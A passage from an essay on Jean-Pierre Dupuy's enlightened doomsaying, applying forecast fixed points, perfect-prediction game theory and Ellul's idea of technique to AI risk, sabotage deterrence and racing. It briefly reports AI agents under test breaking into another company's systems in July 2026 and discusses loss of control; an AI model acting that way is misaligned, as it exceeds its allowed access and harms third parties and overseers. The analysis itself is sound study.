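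If people reacted much more strongly to bad news, for example with a power of 100 instead of 2 in the formula, the consistent forecast would fall to about 3%. It could never reach zero, because a forecast of zero always returns the probability to 50%. This closely resembles Dupuy's break at ε = 0, and it follows from ordinary probability alone.

An exaggerated forecast can be more useful than the true one. If forecasters publish 27%, the risk is 27%, but if they publish 50%, it falls to 12.5%. So a prophet who cares only about preventing the disaster, like Jonas's false prophet, has a reason to lie. This result is uncomfortable for scientists, who would soon lose their credibility if they lied regularly.

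There may also be no forecast that stays correct once people react to it. If governments do nothing until the forecast reaches 10%, and then pass laws that cut the risk from 50% to 1%, every forecast below 10% is too low and every forecast of 10% or more is too high. Dupuy's method needs people to respond gradually, or at least needs a forecaster who happens to find a forecast that matches the resulting risk.

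Dupuy's ε resembles the 27%, but he means something different by it. In the illustration, the future can go one of two ways, and 27% measures how likely the bad one is. Dupuy says that the future is fixed and the accident is already part of it, "rather like a slip of the pen". By 2020 he had stopped calling ε a probability, because probabilities apply to outcomes that exclude each other, and he thinks a fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, superimposed. The catastrophe is there to deter people, and its absence to give them hope.

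Dupuy also wants the weight to be as small as possible, and infinitesimal for a world nuclear war. Forecasters in the illustration can't choose the number this way, because it depends on how dangerous the situation is and how strongly people respond.

### Dupuy against the collapsologists

From 2015, Dupuy had an opportunity to distinguish his position from that of the collapsologists. The movement's founders, Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, borrowed from both Jonas and Dupuy. Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, went furthest, writing in 2019 that the collapse of globalised society was possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030, and that people could change its course only marginally.

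In his 2020 article, Dupuy called the collapsologists' cause just but their thinking seriously deficient. In his view, Cochet announces a future that doesn't depend on what people do and forgets that the announcement itself has effects. The collapsologists have real influence on public opinion, Dupuy writes, and because they don't think about how to use it, they add to the panic.

He supports this with a 1949 passage by the German philosopher Karl Jaspers. Jaspers wrote that people who are certain war is coming help bring it about by their certainty. People who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war without wanting to. Only those who see the danger and never forget it can behave rationally and do what they can to prevent it. Dupuy applies this to catastrophes in general. He says that blissful optimists and collapsologists both discourage people from acting and so make disaster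 more likely, although only the collapsologists turn out to be right if it happens.

In the numerical illustration so far, a forecast of certain doom has made everyone safe. To fit Jaspers, suppose that some people give up when the news gets bad enough, which adds p³ to the risk. Two forecasts now stay true after people hear them, 28% and 100%. People who hear that doom is certain stop trying, and it comes. But this happens only at complete certainty. A forecast of 90% leaves a risk of 73%, and if forecasters keep correcting from there, they end up at 28%. So in this example even a small amount of doubt would be enough to get people out of fatalism, though with a different formula it might not be.

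Dupuy was also annoyed that the collapsologists credited him with the idea that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they believe it is certain. He calls this absurd and says it confuses certainty with necessity. Certainty is about what people know, while an event is necessary, in his sense, if it is part of the fixed future, whether or not anybody knows it.

But Dupuy's own book made this an easy mistake. Defilippi (2021), in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, quotes passages from 2002 in which Dupuy says that people should act as if they faced a fate in order to avert it, and that they must make the catastrophe "inéluctable", or inescapable. Jonas's rule that people should treat a possible catastrophe as certain when making decisions is even closer to what the collapsologists said.

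Servigne and Stevens were not quite as fatalistic as Dupuy suggests. They wrote that the collapse was certain and for that reason not tragic, because admitting it gave people a chance to avoid catastrophic consequences. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, argue that each side misread the other and that the dispute is largely unfounded. Dupuy's complaint seems fair against Cochet, who left people almost nothing to do except prepare to survive, but much weaker against Servigne and Stevens.

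### Three kinds of forecast about AI

Dupuy has not applied this scheme to AI in detail. He comes nearest in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), where he discusses Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk". Dupuy notes that Bostrom put the chance of apocalypse before the end of the century at 20%, and that the British astronomer Martin Rees put it at 50%. He names AI, synthetic biology and nanobiotechnology among the technologies that carry this danger.

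By Dupuy's standards, "doom is certain" is the worst thing to say about AI. If people believe it and give up, they help bring doom about, and if they believe it and stop AI development, the prediction turns out to be false. Even the most pessimistic well-known writers on AI usually leave a few per cent for survival, and in the second version of the illustration those few per cent are decisive. A campaigner who says that doom is certain *unless* governments stop the race is more like a traffic forecaster, and is not a prophet in Dupuy's sense.

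A milder fatalism is more common among people who build AI. They say that somebody will build superintelligence in any case, so the only question is who does it and how carefully. This resembles the collapsologists' position, which also treats the event as certain and its consequences as open. Jonas had this sort of argument in mind when he warned against declaring something inevitable too early, though he did not write about this one. If every company believes that superintelligence is inevitable, each has a reason to hurry, and the forecast comes true.

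"All will be well" is a forecast of zero risk. It refutes itself if AI is dangerous and only people's worry makes it safer. But if Yann LeCun is right that the risk is under 0.01% even without special precautions, the optimistic forecast is consistent. Replacing the formula's 50% with 0.01% gives a fixed point of about 0.01%. So neither Jaspers nor Dupuy can show from the logic of forecasts alone that optimists about AI are wrong. Someone would first have to show that AI is dangerous, and AI experts disagree about that.

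High prices for AI shares don't show that investors aren't privately afraid of catastrophe either. An idea that Dupuy takes from the investor Peter Thiel explains why. Suppose that a share will be worth $100 if capitalism survives, and that an investor gives this a 10% chance. He might be expected to pay $10. But if capitalism collapses, nothing he owns will matter, so he considers only the futures in which it survives, and in all of those the share is worth $100. Thiel thought that investors had reasoned more or less like this in recent bubbles. Investors in AI companies could do the same, though neither Thiel nor Dupuy was writing about AI companies here.

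A numerical estimate such as 20% avoids both extremes, but forecasters rarely say how they assume people will react to it. The figure could be the risk if everyone carries on as now, or the risk after governments have heard the warning and acted on it. In the illustration, two forecasters who agree about everything could honestly publish 50% and 27%. Some of the disagreement among AI experts may come from this difference in assumptions, which would be easy to check by asking them for both estimates.

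Dupuy would object to the number for another reason, which is that people hear 20% as "probably not". A government following his recipe would announce something like "We will keep control of AI, barring an accident", which sounds like a company press release. The announcement would work as Dupuy intends only if people kept the accident constantly in mind, and the sentence alone gives them no reason to.

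Dupuy's 2022 article brings out a further difficulty. In his reading of Bostrom, an existential catastrophe can be either extinction or a permanent failure to move beyond the present human condition. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to transcend that condition, admit that pursuing this goal greatly increases the risk of extinction, but they consider refusing to pursue it no less of a catastrophe. Enlightened doomsaying relies on everybody wanting to avoid the same future, so it has little to offer people who see both outcomes as disasters, some of whom run AI companies.

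### Near misses and the break-in of July 2026

Dupuy had trouble finding examples of a future that contains a catastrophe and also avoids it. His best example is the near miss. He writes that the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during and after the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that deterrence didn't work and that "we lucked out". Dupuy thinks this may be too hasty, because the wars that nearly happened perhaps protected people from complacency and so helped to prevent a real one. He concludes from the Cold War that we should stay neither too close to the abyss nor too far from it.

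Dupuy distinguishes a near miss from an ordinary safe outcome through his daughter's experience. She took the daily Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same flight disappeared into the sea. He was still shaken years later, and he asks whether he would have felt the same if she had flown a week or a year earlier. Planes land safely every day, but in a near miss, he says, the image of the catastrophe is present beneath its absence.

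This describes the feeling well but fits badly with projected time. Saying that his daughter nearly died means that she could easily have been on the other plane. In projected time, whatever never happens is impossible, so she could not have been on it. Dupuy needs the superposition to avoid this conclusion. In occurring time, the near miss can be explained without it, because a branch in which she took the later flight lies very close to the real one.

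In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". If this was a near miss in Dupuy's sense, it should have come close to a much larger catastrophe, made that catastrophe easy to imagine, and kept people on their guard afterwards.

It is not clear that the July break-in came close to catastrophe. In the nuclear cases, people knew what stood between them and war, perhaps one officer's decision, and they knew what the missiles would do. Nobody can say how many more things would have had to go wrong in July for people to lose control of AI for good. The break-in was also an accident that did actual but limited harm, rather than a catastrophe that luck prevented.

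It did better at making the danger imaginable. Until then, anyone picturing AI agents escaping human control had to rely on thought experiments and laboratory tests. Now there is an actual case, which is something like the image Dupuy wants people to have in mind. But the case is a break-in, and people still have to imagine the rest of the catastrophe.

The early signs on the last point were fairly good. Within about two months the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about pacing their work, and heads of government were calling for restraint. Other events that autumn, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation post, could explain this equally well. An incident that ends without great harm can also teach people that such things turn out all right. Dupuy's account of the Cold War depends on alarm outweighing this reassurance every time. The test for AI will be how people react to the fifth or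 tenth such incident.

Some catastrophes never produce a near miss. In the 2022 article, Dupuy wonders if people should most fear a long decline in which they adapt to worse and worse conditions. He retells the story of Easter Island, whose people, on the older account, destroyed themselves by cutting down their trees. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo instead blame rats for the loss of the trees, and see the islanders' survival as a success. Without wood for canoes, the islanders could no longer fish at sea, but they still had the rats to eat. Dupuy asks if anyone would want to live like that.

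If people gradually handed decisions over to AI and forgot how to make them, that would be a catastrophe of this sort, with no single date to write into the future and no narrow escape to remember. Enlightened doomsaying seems to have little to offer here. Dupuy appears to recognize this, since his title evokes a world that ends in a long whimper.

### Does ε mean anything?

Dupuy's change of mind about ε creates a difficulty. If ε is a probability, as he wrote in 2005, then his fixed future looks very much like an ordinary uncertain one. If it isn't, as he wrote in 2020, it is hard to see how it can be "as small as possible", since he gives no scale for measuring it. His analogy with quantum physics doesn't help much, because the weights in a quantum superposition give the probability of each measurement result. Dupuy says that he won't press the analogy because it would raise too many problems.

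Dupuy may not need a number for ε. He needs the announced future to include the catastrophe, and a story can include a murder without giving it a numerical weight. This defence saves the idea but makes it useless for some purposes. A regulator deciding whether to delay an AI model for three months needs to know roughly how much the delay will reduce the risk, and an ε that can't be measured doesn't help with that, though Dupuy would probably say that he was never trying to help with it.

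### Would plain warnings do as well?

The traffic service does its work without metaphysics, as do most climate scientists, who publish scenarios that depend on future emissions. In the illustration above, an ordinary formula produces both the fixed point and the break at zero. These cases raise the question of what projected time adds.

Dupuy's answer is that conditional warnings don't move people because they place the disaster in a possible future that nobody believes in. Researchers could test this psychological claim by giving one group a conditional warning about AI and another a description of the disaster as a settled future event, then comparing the groups' support for costly precautions. Dupuy's examples, such as Bergson's memory of 1914, suggest that people disbelieve in disasters, but not that presenting the future as fixed would change this.

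The Doomsday Clock is the nearest thing to a real trial of Dupuy's idea. Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has shown the danger to humanity as a number of minutes to midnight. Defilippi argues that the clock puts the idea into practice because it is meant to close the gap between knowing and believing, uses fear to serve reason, and makes people look at the present from the point of view of the end. The scientists who started it were open about using fear. Eugene Rabinowitch, a founder of the *Bulletin*, wanted to "frighten men into rationality".

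Yet the clock behaves like a conditional warning, since its setting changes and a fixed future would not. Its editors moved it back to seventeen minutes to midnight in 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed an arms treaty, and forward to 100 seconds in 2020. Defilippi's three reasons also don't show that the clock changed what any government did. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the first setting, seven minutes to midnight, because it looked right.

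The democratic version of the prophecy also raises the question of what people are supposed to believe, since everyone treats the future as fixed while knowing that it depends on them. Dupuy calls this a convention that people give themselves. But Jonas recommended more or less the same thing, acting as if a catastrophe were fixed when making decisions, without a new theory of time. In an interview with André (2020), the philosopher Catherine Larrère places Dupuy beside Jonas and describes enlightened doomsaying as a kind of negative foresight, in which planners include the catastrophe in their projections to avoid it. This version is modest and sensible, and it is probably the one that a ministry could use.

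### Does fear paralyse people?

The philosopher Michaël Foessel criticizes catastrophism from a more political direction in *Après la fin du monde* ("after the end of the world", 2012). According to Lourme's *L'apocalypse qui vient* (2013), Foessel thinks that if the end is certain, the time left has no value of its own. Politics then offers only false choices between survival and the end, and between experts and irresponsible people. He would rather have people ask what sort of world they want than simply how to preserve life.

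Lourme does not name Dupuy, and part of the objection does not apply to him because he rejects certainty, but the rest does. A group that organises its whole future around avoiding one disaster will find it hard to discuss anything else. If the only alternatives are extinction and whatever the AI safety experts recommend, voters have little to decide. Dupuy can reply that his democratic prophecy lets the group choose its own future, and that there can be no politics if everyone is dead. But the second reply would justify almost any emergency measure, so it calls for some caution.

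Catherine Larrère and her husband Raphaël, an agronomist and sociologist, argue in *Le pire n'est pas certain* ("the worst is not certain", 2020) that talk of collapse stuns people and stifles their will to act, according to a summary from the Ministère de l'Agriculture. They told André that groups in which collapsologists discuss their fears remind them of Alcoholics Anonymous, which helps individuals but has never solved the social problem of alcoholism. Their criticism is aimed at the collapsologists, however, and Catherine Larrère counts Dupuy among the strong critics of collapsology.

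The Larrères even give an example of fear working. Late in the nineteenth century, French foresters wanted the state to replant the mountains. Deforestation does its damage slowly, so they exaggerated, claiming that a single axe in the forest could cause a flood. The state passed laws on replanting and restoring mountain land. These foresters were false prophets of the kind who do well in the numerical illustration. They had a clear remedy, and the state was able to carry it out.

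Gillouard uses the French philosopher Simone Weil to argue that belief in an inescapable catastrophe does not have to make people passive. In 1934 she predicted that modern civilisation would collapse, perhaps in a few decades and perhaps in centuries, and she kept working against oppression until she died. He concludes that such a belief can move people to act if they already feel a duty to, and if they think the catastrophe has begun but its final outcome remains open. One remarkable person doesn't prove much about the public, and Gillouard's condition about duty is the same limit he found in Jonas.

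The effect of fear therefore seems to depend largely on who feels it and what they can do. A citizen who hears that AI may kill everyone but can only worry may well prefer to stop listening. A minister who can require safety tests is more like the French state when the foresters approached it. Dupuy says he wants the public to understand the danger, but his argument is strongest for a small, powerful audience, such as the governments he accuses of ignoring their engineers.

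## Deterrence, perfect prediction and the AI race

Projected time, Dupuy's view of the future as fixed and partly produced by people's expectations of it, is easiest to apply to one group reacting to one forecast. It is harder to apply to rivals, because each has to foresee what the other will do while the other does the same. Dupuy sketched a theory of games for this case in 2000. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) worked out the theory and proved the properties he had conjectured. It explains how people who expect others to predict their actions could trust each other. It also implies, at least in simple games, that such people could not deter each other with threats, which is a problem for Dupuy's philosophy of nuclear deterrence.

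### Players who expect others to foresee them

The theory builds on Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if he foresaw that the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Some people take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more either way. Others take only the opaque box because they think that if they had been going to take both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left it empty.

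Ordinary game theory uses the same reasoning as people who take both boxes. It assumes that when a player considers a different move, everyone else's earlier moves stay as they are. Fourny and colleagues instead assume that each player thinks that if she were going to act differently, the others would have foreseen it and acted differently beforehand. Her choice is linked to their earlier moves only because they predicted it correctly, not because it caused them.

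The theory covers games with a finite number of moves, in which players take turns and can see every earlier move. Nothing in the game depends on chance, and no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes. All the players are rational in the one-box sense, and everybody knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. They find the outcome by applying two rules, starting from the first move:

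- They strike out any outcome that a player would have avoided on foreseeing it, because another move open to her guarantees her something better.
- If everything still possible after one move is better for the player than everything still possible after her other moves, she makes that move.

They repeat this until one outcome remains, which is the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. It is a fixed point, since everybody can foresee it and nobody then wants to do anything else. Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one. They also prove that it is Pareto-optimal, which here means that no other outcome would be better for both players. Ordinary game theory does not guarantee an equilibrium with this property.

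### The trust game

Suppose that Peter can lend something to Mary. If he refuses, both get 0. If he lends it and she repays him, both get 1. If he lends it and she cheats, she gets 2 and he gets −1.

Game theorists usually solve this by backward induction, starting from the last move. Mary prefers 2 to 1, so she would cheat. Peter knows this and prefers 0 to −1, so he refuses. Both end up with 0, although both could have had 1.

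Under perfect prediction, cheating cannot be the outcome that everyone foresees, because Peter would refuse if he foresaw it, and Mary would then have nobody to cheat. Once the players rule it out, Peter compares 0 for refusing with 1 for trusting, so he trusts Mary, and she repays him.

The obvious objection is that Mary can keep the money once Peter has handed it over. Fourny and colleagues would reply that she cannot consistently intend to, because if she were going to keep it, Peter would have refused to lend it and she would not have it. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem will find this absurd. The paper presents the result as a description of how people behave when they keep promises. But people also repay loans because of courts, reputation and conscience, and the payoffs include none of these. That borrowers often repay is therefore weak evidence that they reason as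 Mary does.

### The deterrence game

Now suppose the first player decides whether to attack a nuclear power. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he attacks and the defender yields, he gets 1 and the defender gets −1. If the defender strikes back, both countries are ruined and each gets −100.

By backward induction, the defender yields if attacked, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. The attacker knows this, so he attacks. The threat to strike back does not deter him, because a rational defender would not carry it out.

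Perfect prediction made Mary honest, but it does not make the defender's threat work. Mutual ruin cannot be what everyone foresees, because the attacker would stay at home if he foresaw it. The players therefore rule it out, which leaves only peace and a successful attack. The attacker prefers a payoff of 1 to 0, so he attacks, and the defender, who can no longer threaten ruin, yields.

Fourny and colleagues do not discuss the deterrence game, but an annex to their paper covers every two-move game of the same shape. There are only 18, because only the order of each player's payoffs matters. Ordinary reasoning and perfect prediction give the same answer in the deterrence game, attack and surrender, and they disagree in only three of the 18. One is the trust game, where perfect prediction is better for both players. In the other two, it leaves the second player worse off than ordinary reasoning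 would. Pareto-optimality doesn't rule out attack and surrender either, since peace is better for the defender but worse for the attacker.

### Why Dupuy needs an accident

Dupuy worked on nuclear weapons long before this paper. His report *La dissuasion nucléaire* (1998), published by the Délégation générale pour l'armement, the French state's arms procurement agency, assessed deterrence from the standpoint of ethics and prudence. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) gave two reasons why threats of retaliation should not work. First, as in the game, a country that has already suffered a first strike gains nothing from a suicidal reply. Second, nobody can learn from examples. Criminal law deters partly because some people break it and others see what happens to them, but even a single failure of nuclear deterrence would be too many.

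In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy adds that countries have seldom practised pure deterrence. It requires each side to leave itself open to the other's missiles, so that neither could attack and survive the retaliation, and armed forces do not like to give up defending their country. He thinks nuclear weapons have instead made a first strike more likely, because each side is tempted to strike first when it expects an attack.

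Some strategists tried to defend deterrence without relying on a threat. Their theory, existential deterrence, holds that nuclear weapons deter by existing, whatever anyone intends or announces. The American philosopher David Lewis compared the weapons to a tiger, which sensible people leave alone whatever its intentions. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought deterrence worked well partly because people feared it might fail in a major crisis.

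Dupuy adopts this view and adds his own theory of time. The deterrence game shows why he then needs the qualification "barring an accident". Once the players had ruled out mutual ruin, nothing in the future they foresaw could deter the attacker. Dupuy's essay *MAD Made World*, which the editors of *Inference* translated and adapted, therefore includes nuclear escalation in the fixed future alongside peace.

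The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium cannot include such an accident, because its games exclude chance. Dupuy seems to accept that existential deterrence needs something other than this equilibrium. Replying to a critic in Inference (2018), he wrote that existential deterrence rests on notions like fate and accident and implies "the absolute renunciation of strategic thinking". An appendix to his later book returns to game theory but, according to his summary, has to reconstruct it radically.

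Ordinary probability can explain much of the same deterrent effect. Suppose that an attack has a chance *q* of escalating into mutual ruin even though nobody chooses it, through panic or a misread radar screen. If the attacker treats the payoffs as quantities, attacking is worth 1 − 101*q* on average. That is negative when *q* exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%, so a small risk of accident deters an attack that a deliberate threat could not deter. According to Dupuy, American and Russian strategists hold a similar view, that only a moderate probability of mutual annihilation can deter a limited attack.

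This calculation also shows that not every risk of accidental war deters an attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance of war by accident even if nobody attacks. An attack must then carry a risk of almost 6% to deter the attacker, because he faces the 5% risk whether or not he attacks. Brodie's fear of what might happen in a crisis therefore helps to deter leaders, since they can avoid the crisis. A computer fault that could start a war at any time, even without a crisis, gives them a reason to repair the computer or get rid of the missiles, but it doesn't deter them from attacking.

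Dupuy does not think anyone should welcome deterrence, even if his defence of it succeeds. If threatening to kill a million North Koreans is the only way to keep the peace, a person who judges acts by their results must call the threat right, although killing a million people is wrong. Official French doctrine avoids the contradiction by holding that France forms the intention to kill possibly up to sixty million people so that it will never have to act on that intention. Dupuy thinks his own theory rules out this answer. In projected time, everything that could happen does happen, so a state that is able to kill a billion people has "already, as it were, killed them". He concludes that merely possessing the weapons is an abomination, and he sits on the board of a French disarmament group.

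Someone who holds the ordinary view of time can reject that conclusion and still worry about deterrence. Ward Wilson, whose criticism Dupuy was answering in Inference, argues that deterrence works reasonably well but has to work perfectly, which nothing run by human beings can do. He recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis Fidel Castro urged Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if war seemed imminent, so at least one leader did not have the preferences assumed in the game. Dupuy replies that perfectly rational leaders would be no safer, because they could not believe each other's threats.

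### Threatening a rival's AI project

Some strategists now want to apply deterrence to AI. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first through cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it already described the position of the great powers.

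The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the game is different because a state can sabotage its rival without destroying itself. Suppose one state is deciding whether to rush towards superintelligence. If it holds back, both states get 0. If it rushes and its rival does nothing, the first state gets 10 and the rival gets −10. If the rival sabotages the project, each gets −1. These numbers are invented, but their order seems reasonable.

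| Game | If the first player holds back | If the second player carries out the threat, or cheats | If she does not | Backward induction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0, 0 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | Refuse | Trust and repay |
| Nuclear deterrence | 0, 0 | −100, −100 | 1, −1 | Attack and yield | Attack and yield |
| AI sabotage | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 10, −10 | Hold back | Rush and succeed |

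Backward induction supports the proposal. The rival would rather lose 1 than 10, so it would carry out the sabotage, and the first state knows this and holds back. Perfect prediction leads to the opposite result. The first state would hold back if it foresaw sabotage, so the players rule out sabotage, and the first state rushes ahead while its rival does nothing. This is one of the two games in the annex where perfect prediction hurts the second player.

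In practice, no government with a cyberweapon ready would see a rival's project go ahead and conclude that it had been going to tolerate the project all along. But Mary's reason for not cheating in the trust game has exactly the same form. Anyone who likes the theory because it makes people honest must also accept that it makes them unable to punish, so Dupuy's game theory does not support AI deterrence.

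The proposal also has more ordinary weaknesses. If the state whose data centres are bombed might retaliate with nuclear weapons, the rival's payoff from sabotage falls from −1 towards −100. The rival would then rather accept defeat, and its threat of sabotage is as hard to believe as the nuclear threat.

A rival must also be able to recognise a dangerous AI project. Dupuy says Russia faces a similar problem with missiles. Nobody can tell whether a ballistic missile carries a nuclear warhead until it lands, so official Russian doctrine treats any missile approaching Russian territory as a nuclear attack. From outside, a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one training a better chatbot. A state that assumed the worst each time would attack many harmless projects, but waiting for proof might mean acting too late.

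### Races in which everyone may lose

Deterrence assumes that a state can avoid disaster by holding back, which may not be true in an AI race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the AI causes a catastrophe, both players suffer it, whoever built the AI.

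A simplified version of the game shows the main result. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 100 for each player. A player who deploys first can expect 10 − 20 = −10. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −20, since it bears the same risk without the prize. So it deploys, although it expects a loss. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead, the figures are −190 and −200, and the player still deploys. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change the choice, because the player bears the same risk whether it or its rival deploys.

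Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because a larger catastrophe makes deployment more harmful without making anybody less willing to deploy. Tan contrasts this with mutually assured destruction, where people expect a large enough disaster to restrain both sides. The two cases differ because a player has no reason to hold back over a risk it will face whether or not it holds back, which is also why some nuclear accidents are useless as deterrents.

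Deterrence therefore depends on whether holding back reduces the risk. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000 and a player's delay gave safety researchers time to cut its probability from 20% to 18%, waiting would be worth −180 and deploying −190, so the player would wait. A larger catastrophe does deter in this case, because even a small cut in the risk becomes worth more than the prize. Tan's result holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless and the danger will be no smaller when it does. Those conditions may hold for a company in third place, but not for a leading company that could slow the whole field by slowing down.

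Other models differ on this point. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that two players can settle on safe development if the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. Their players have not yet decided whether to race, while Tan's are already racing. In a 2016 paper that Tan also discusses, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argue that strong competition makes developers cut back on safety to gain speed.

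Tan also expects that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, will not stop the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. The calls for a slowdown after the break-in of July 2026 would be serious evidence against this prediction only if they led to an actual delay.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is to make developers legally liable for unsafe deployment, with damages set at twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, because a two-player race has two victims. No court could collect these damages after human extinction, but Tan replies that liability would still make developers careful, because they cannot know beforehand whether a failure will be small or total. Another remedy is to share the winnings, for instance through agreements to distribute windfall profits, so that coming second is less bad.

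### Can AI rivals foresee each other?

Tan's players take their rival's behaviour as given, as players in ordinary game theory do. If they expected their rival to predict their choices, the race might end differently. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the theory to games with simultaneous moves, including the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies each get 2 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. In ordinary game theory both race. Under Fourny's rule, neither would accept 0, since racing guarantees it at least 1, so the players rule out both outcomes in which only one races. That leaves racing together or slowing down together, and they slow down. The result is less general than the one for games in which players take turns, because some simultaneous games have no such equilibrium.

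Real AI companies and governments hardly meet the theory's assumptions. They hide their best models and their plans from each other, so they often don't know what their rivals have already done. They also don't know that their rivals reason like people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. The theory leaves out luck, which partly determines whether a powerful AI turns out to be safe. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, himself calls the assumption that players know everything about each other "outrageously unrealistic".

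His defence, which goes back to Dupuy, is that the players don't have to foresee each other as long as they believe they do. If two companies each sincerely believed they could foresee the other's choice, both would slow down, and each would find its prediction correct. But the belief has to be mutual. If Peter wrongly thinks Mary reasons as he does, he trusts her and loses his money. A company that slowed down on the same mistaken belief could lose the race. The belief is also hard to maintain between competitors who regularly surprise each other with new models.

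The assumptions fit some machines better. Fourny points out that programs that can read each other's code could literally predict each other's decisions and reach agreements that suit both sides. This might matter if companies let AI agents negotiate for them. However, both sides would have to be able to inspect the agents' code, which companies have good commercial reasons to refuse. Even if they agreed, being able to read a modern AI system's code does not mean being able to predict what it will do.

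Fourny also makes a more practical suggestion, that people who don't believe in perfect prediction can work out what perfect predictors would do and then sign a binding contract to do it. For the two AI companies, that would be a contract to slow down together. It would work because each side could check on the other and penalise a breach, which is how rivals who can't predict each other ordinarily come to cooperate. Tan argues, however, that mutual inspection slows a race during development but becomes unstable near the end, when one side may be tempted to break out and win. A share of the winnings would then give that side a better reason to stay in the agreement than any theory of time would.

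## Ellul's idea of technique as a system that runs itself

Jacques Ellul thought that modern societies adopt the most efficient method almost automatically, whoever is in charge, and that they had been doing so for more than a century before anyone built a computer. He doubted that the choices of companies and governments make much difference. Game theorists, by contrast, treat an AI race as a series of such choices, and expect them to change if the payoffs change. If Ellul was right, people have never controlled AI development, so they can't lose control of it in the future.

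### What technique means

In the ordinary sense, a technique is any regular method for getting a result, such as striking a flint in a certain way to make a spark. Ellul defined modern technique much more broadly, as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development.

Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, describes how technique changed. Older societies used techniques in a few limited areas, made little effort to improve them, and seldom passed them on to their neighbours. People could therefore fit their techniques to the life they wanted to lead. Ellul thought this changed around the end of the eighteenth century, when several conditions coincided: a long build-up of technical experience, growing populations, a favourable economy, a society that could be reshaped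 easily, and people who deliberately set out to improve their methods. He did not think the West had been destined for this change.

Ellul's "technique" includes bureaucracy, advertising, propaganda and economic planning as well as machines. *Technique and Control*, a study of his sociology, attributes many misunderstandings to the translation of the French word into English as "technology". In AI, then, technique includes data centres, the benchmarks that rank models and the office procedures for deciding when to release one.

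Ellul also distinguished technique from applied science. Steam engines worked long before physicists could explain them, and modern scientists can do little without technical equipment. AI fits this pattern quite well. Engineers found that larger neural networks trained on more data usually perform better, but they still cannot explain in any detail how a trained network arrives at its answers.

### The traits of technique

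Ellul often writes as though technique had a will of its own. Heystee takes this as a manner of speaking and, as far as possible, restates his claims in terms of what people do, which makes them easier to check. Ellul published the claims in 1954, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, so none of the AI examples below is his.

Ellul used the term "automatism" for his view that once people have measured which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to decide, just as they don't decide whether four is greater than three. An AI company behaves this way when it tests two ways of training a model and keeps the one that scores higher. But Ellul's claim is partly true by definition, because he does not count a decision as technical if someone makes it on other grounds. His further claim, that decisions on other grounds are becoming rarer and matter less, can be tested.

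**Self-augmentation.** Every new technique creates problems that people can solve only with more techniques, so the number of techniques keeps growing, and faster each time. Heystee's example is software that recognises images and processes language, which people needed because earlier computers had produced more data than anyone could read. A newer example is AI that writes code faster than programmers can check it, so companies use AI to check it too.

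Ellul went further and held that the existing state of technique alone determines the next advance. Heystee therefore says that neither curiosity nor financial incentives produced AI. This is hard to believe, because money has affected at least the speed of AI development. Only very rich companies, or investors who expect a large return, will pay to train a leading model, and AI research slowed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after funders lost patience.

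**Unity.** Techniques depend on each other so closely that nobody can keep the good ones and discard the rest. Heystee points out that software depends on mining, schools and cities, all of which increasingly depend on software. In *Société technicienne*, a talk comparing Ellul with the theologian Paul Tillich, Vandenbroeck adds that Ellul also saw the good and bad effects of a single technique as inseparable, and so considered it an illusion that people need only use it well. For example, AI that finds security holes helps both the engineers who repair them and the thieves who exploit them.

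Ellul's own example was nuclear energy, where he argued that researchers had to develop the atomic bomb before they could build power stations. But Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb exploded, and Canada later built nuclear power stations without ever building a bomb. Bombs and power stations rely on much of the same knowledge, but people could choose to build one without the other.

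**Universality.** Technique spreads to every country and into every part of life. Heystee's examples are the rivalry between great powers over computing and the image-generating programs that have brought technique into art. Ellul thought the remaining differences between civilisations were superficial by comparison.

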